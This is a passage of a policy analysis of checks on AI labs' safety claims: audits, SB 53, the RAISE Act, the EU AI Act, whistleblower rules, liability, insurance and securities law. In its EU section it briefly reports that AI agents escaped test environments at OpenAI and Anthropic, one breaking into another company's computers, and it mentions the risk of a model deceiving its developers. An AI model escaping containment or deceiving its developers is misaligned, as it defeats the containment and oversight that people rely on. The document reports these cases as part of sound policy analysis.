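Random assignment would be harder to copy because only a few organisations can evaluate the most advanced AI models, whereas Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year. If there were three qualified evaluators, each lab would soon know all of them well. Labs still couldn't choose their own evaluators, which may matter more than how well they know them.

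### Auditing against the lab's own rules

Even an honest auditor can reach a misleading result if the lab wrote the standard. Suppose one lab makes ten demanding promises and keeps eight, while another makes two easy promises and keeps both. An auditor who checks only for compliance would give the first lab 80% and the second 100%. Similarly, Gallagher thinks Anthropic would probably pass an audit against the thin framework it wrote for California.

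In financial accounting, a company doesn't write the rules for its own audit. The Financial Accounting Standards Board, an expert non-profit, writes American accounting standards, and a federal regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), oversees the board. Gallagher would like something similar for AI. One model is a proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, in which the government sets the outcomes and licensed private bodies work out how to achieve them.

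Dean Ball, a policy analyst, argues that AI is changing too fast for lawmakers to know the best standards, so he sees it as a strength that California's law doesn't prescribe any. Gallagher accepts that politicians shouldn't write the technical details, but replies that this doesn't mean labs should write them for themselves.

The accounting comparison has limits. Accountants measure in dollars even when they disagree about what an asset is worth, but AI evaluators have no agreed unit for the risk that a model will deceive its developers. An early standard could therefore easily reward whatever is simplest to measure. Accounting also hasn't solved the problem of who pays the auditors. Duflo and colleagues note that the United States created a body to oversee auditors in 2002 but didn't require companies to change auditors regularly, although three former SEC chairmen had testified in favour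 of such a rule.

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body that would test advanced models before release, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). The talks grew out of a July essay by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who proposed a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organization supervised by the SEC. American stockbrokers generally have to belong to it, and it can fine them or bar them from the business.

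Compulsory membership matters most. An AI standards body that could only publish disappointing test results would resemble Responsible Care in the 1990s. It would be closer to the nuclear industry's institute if labs needed its approval to sell a model. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testing can't change companies' behaviour without measurement standards, ways to tell the right people about a failure, and a duty to fix the fault.

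Elon Musk suggested that labs test one another's models, including several Chinese ones. Rivals would have the skill and a strong motive to find faults, which hired auditors often lack. But they would also have a motive to exaggerate those faults, and each lab would learn a lot about its rivals' products. Their findings would be most useful if they came with a test that a neutral evaluator could repeat.

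### What the laws require

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Both states also require system cards, according to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*. The EU's AI Act goes further in some respects by requiring developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, not just follow their own policies. The last column of the table shows how long Anthropic would take to earn the amount of the maximum fine at its third-quarter 2026 revenue of $16.8 billion.

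| Law | Who enforces it | Maximum fine | Time to earn it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53, in force since January 2026 | California's attorney general | $1 million per violation | 8 minutes |
| RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | New York's attorney general, with a new office in the state's financial regulator | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 8 to 24 minutes |
| AI Act, with fines for these developers since August 2026 | The European Commission | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 11 days |

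Suppose a lab could gain $280 million, or 5% of Anthropic's monthly revenue, by skipping a safeguard and shipping a month early. California would have to find 280 separate violations to cancel the gain. A European fine could reach about $2 billion at Anthropic's current revenue, which would deter the lab if it had more than a 14% chance of paying the full amount. The actual maximum would be lower because the law uses the previous year's turnover and Anthropic is growing fast.

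The laws differ just as much in who looks for violations. Gallagher's main criticism of the American laws is that nobody independent verifies whether a lab followed its framework. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about whether a lab complies with its framework, which comes close to a ban on safety-washing. But it exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. A lab that sincerely and reasonably believed three engineers were enough for its safety tests would face little risk of a penalty for saying so.

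The European Commission can evaluate AI models itself and restrict their access to the market, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (August 2026). The first big test of these powers concerns the AI agents that escaped from test environments at OpenAI and Anthropic. By mid-October, the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (October 2026). On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

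Some lawyers argue that the Act's exemption for research puts such tests outside the Commission's authority. If they are right, the law covers a model that a company sells but not the same model when it breaks into another company's computers during a test. Testing is already the stage that outsiders see least.

### When a weak rule backfires

A badly aimed safety rule can reduce safety even if everyone obeys it. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) study a lab that builds a general-purpose model and a specialist firm that adapts it, for example into a medical screening tool. The lab first makes the model safe to some degree. The specialist can then do more safety work, and the two share the revenue.

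In the simplest version of their model, customers pay more for a safer product. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each unit of safety in the finished product brings in 4, which the two companies split equally, and that doing x units of safety work costs a company x². Each company then earns 2 from each extra unit of safety, while a little more work costs it 2x per unit. These are equal when x is 1, so each company does one unit. The product has 2 units of safety, and each company earns 4 − 1 = 3.

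A regulator now requires the specialist's product to have a safety of at least 1.6. This rule can do harm even though the product already has a safety of 2, because the lab now knows that the specialist will have to reach 1.6 even if the lab does nothing.

| Rule | Lab's safety work | Specialist's safety work | Final safety | Lab's profit | Specialist's profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
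| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Specialist must reach 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 0.64 |
| Lab must reach 1.2, and specialist 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 3.36 | 3.36 |

The lab stops its safety work and earns more. The specialist does all the safety work and stays in business only because a small profit is better than none. With these numbers, a minimum below 1.5 has no effect, one between 1.5 and 2 makes the product less safe, and one above 2 makes it safer.

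The last row shows Laufer and colleagues' more hopeful result. Without rules, each company does too little because the other gets half of the benefit. A minimum that applies to both commits each to doing more, and both end up richer.

The model gives a reason not to regulate only the uses of AI while exempting general-purpose AI systems. SB 53 and the RAISE Act avoid this mistake because they apply to the developers of the largest systems. However, the model assumes that the regulator can measure safety perfectly and punish every shortfall. If the regulator could see only documents, a legal minimum might make both companies write better documents.

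### Amodei's proposals and the charge of capture

In his November essay, Amodei outlined a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and government control over the pace of the most advanced AI. According to Rubio-Licht, OpenAI has backed one of these elements by supporting the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that would require leading labs to embed outside evaluators.

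The first three elements would make safety work easier to observe, and a legal duty would stop a lab from turning an evaluator away. The other two would help in a different way. If every lab must wait 60 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one, a careful lab no longer falls behind its rivals by waiting. Such a speed limit could therefore weaken selection against careful labs even if outsiders learned nothing new about any of them.

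*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks repeated his charge of regulatory capture. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but doubts that an industry in such a race should be allowed to regulate itself.

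Capture can mean rules that crush small competitors, but it can also mean a lab trading laws that already bind it for institutions that don't exist yet. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found signs of this in a proposal that OpenAI published in mid-2026. The proposal described pre-emption, under which federal law would override state laws, in much more detail than the tests, thresholds and assessors that the new system would depend on. If Congress passed pre-emption first, labs would escape SB 53, and its replacement might take years.

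Anthropic says pre-emption should be "surgical", leaving states free to regulate whatever the federal law doesn't cover. The White House wants broader pre-emption. In March 2026 it recommended overriding state AI laws but proposed no federal requirements for safety frameworks or independent checks, according to Gallagher. A simple safeguard would be to keep state laws in force until the federal assessors had started work. If a lab opposed even that, critics would have better evidence of regulatory capture than they have now.

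Congress may become more receptive. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Democrats will control both houses from January 2027. But Trump could still veto bills, and none of the five elements was federal law in early December.

### Whistleblowers

Employees can already see much of what an auditor would spend weeks trying to find. Suppose 200 people know that a lab has broken a safety promise, and each has a 1% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, there is an 87% chance that at least one will. If only 20 people know, the chance falls to 18%. Legal protection could make each person more likely to speak up. But a lab can make a report less likely by telling fewer people. Anthropic had security reasons for cutting the number of staff who see its full risk report, but this also left fewer potential witnesses.

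SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law, if their job is to assess or manage serious safety risks. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company. An engineer on a product team who finds a problem may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects reports of illegal acts and so may not cover the many legal practices that worry lab employees.

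Whistleblower protection also can't make up for a fall in the share price, which may cost someone with millions of dollars in unsold shares more than being fired would. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in large cases, which could offset such a loss, but it pays only when a company has broken securities law.

### Liability and insurance

Lawsuits make a lab pay for harm it causes, so a lab that expects them has a reason to prevent the harm whether or not anyone is watching. They work best for common injuries with an identifiable victim, and badly for catastrophes, where the damage can exceed everything the company has. A developer worth $1.75 trillion could cover less than a fifth of $10 trillion in damage from an AI system, so it would ignore most of that possible loss when deciding how careful to be.

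Insurers could make labs pay now for the risk of a future lawsuit. Suppose a policy covers a loss of $1 billion, and a careful lab has a 2% yearly chance of causing one while a careless lab has a 6% chance. Fair premiums would be $20 million and $60 million, so the careful lab would save $40 million a year. But an insurer that couldn't tell the labs apart would have to charge both the same. Insurers therefore have a reason to demand audits and, unlike customers, to keep demanding them when nothing has gone wrong.

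Some insurers currently want to exclude AI risks from their policies. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to approve or reject insurers' requests to do so, and to require AI companies that sell to the state to have explicit cover for these risks. They also want governments to demand audits when buying AI for uses such as health and defence. Governments that did this would use their purchases to reward actual safety practices, without needing a new regulator.

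### Statements to shareholders

Securities law became a more important check on Anthropic when it listed its shares in November 2026. People who bought shares in the offering can sue over a materially false statement in the prospectus without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Most other checks on false claims depend on bad faith, but this one also applies to a sincere lab that gets its facts wrong, though honest opinions are harder to challenge. For later statements, shareholders generally have to show that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true.

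The law may already have led to some disclosures. For example, Anthropic declared in an amendment to its prospectus that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. It might have told the public anyway, but a company about to sell shares has a strong legal reason not to leave out important facts.

Securities law also gives labs a reason to be vague. A court can check whether a lab tested a model for six weeks, as it claimed, but usually can't check whether it takes safety "extremely seriously". Careful lawyers may therefore replace precise safety claims with vague assurances, which would make it harder for outsiders to compare labs.

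Securities law protects shareholders rather than the public. If investors learn that a lab exaggerated its safety work and the share price doesn't fall, they have no loss to recover. The penalty for false safety claims is therefore largest when investors care about safety, and there is little evidence that they do. Google, Meta and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, are also publicly traded. OpenAI and Safe Superintelligence aren't. The rules against fraud also cover private share sales, but these two companies publish much less that an investor could challenge.

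### How far each check exists

The table ranks the checks from the most established to the least, as of early December 2026.

| Check | Current state | Does it make safety work easier to see? | Does it make faking costlier? | Can the lab steer it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Securities law | In force for listed labs | A little | Yes, for precise claims | By being vague |
| Liability | Courts already hear claims | Through evidence in lawsuits | Yes, for common harms | By settling early |
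| EU AI Act | In force, with formal investigations planned | Yes, if the Commission uses its powers | Yes | Partly, through its own framework |
| SB 53 | In force | A little | Hardly, at $1 million | Yes, by promising less |
| Whistleblower protection | In force in California for some staff | Yes | Yes, by making exposure likelier | By limiting who knows |
| Embedded evaluators | Working at Anthropic since October | Yes | Somewhat | Yes, by choosing them and removing findings |
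| RAISE Act | Passed, not yet in effect | A little | Hardly | Yes, by promising less |
| Insurance that depends on audits | Proposed | Yes | Yes | By choosing a lenient insurer |
| Industry standards body | Under discussion in September | Probably | Only if it can block a release | Depends on who runs it |
| Federal law on Amodei's lines | Proposed | Yes | Yes | Through lobbying |
| Auditors chosen at random, paid from a pool and rechecked | No known example in AI | Yes | Yes | With difficulty |

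The arrangement at the bottom has the best experimental evidence behind it. Finding enough qualified evaluators, and persuading labs to give access to people they hadn't chosen, would be much harder than funding it. If Anthropic paid 0.1% of its revenue into a common pool, it would contribute about $67 million a year. METR's eleven-week study of Anthropic's research took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. At $500,000 per person per year, that is roughly $260,000 of work, so Anthropic's contribution alone could fund around 250 such studies a year.
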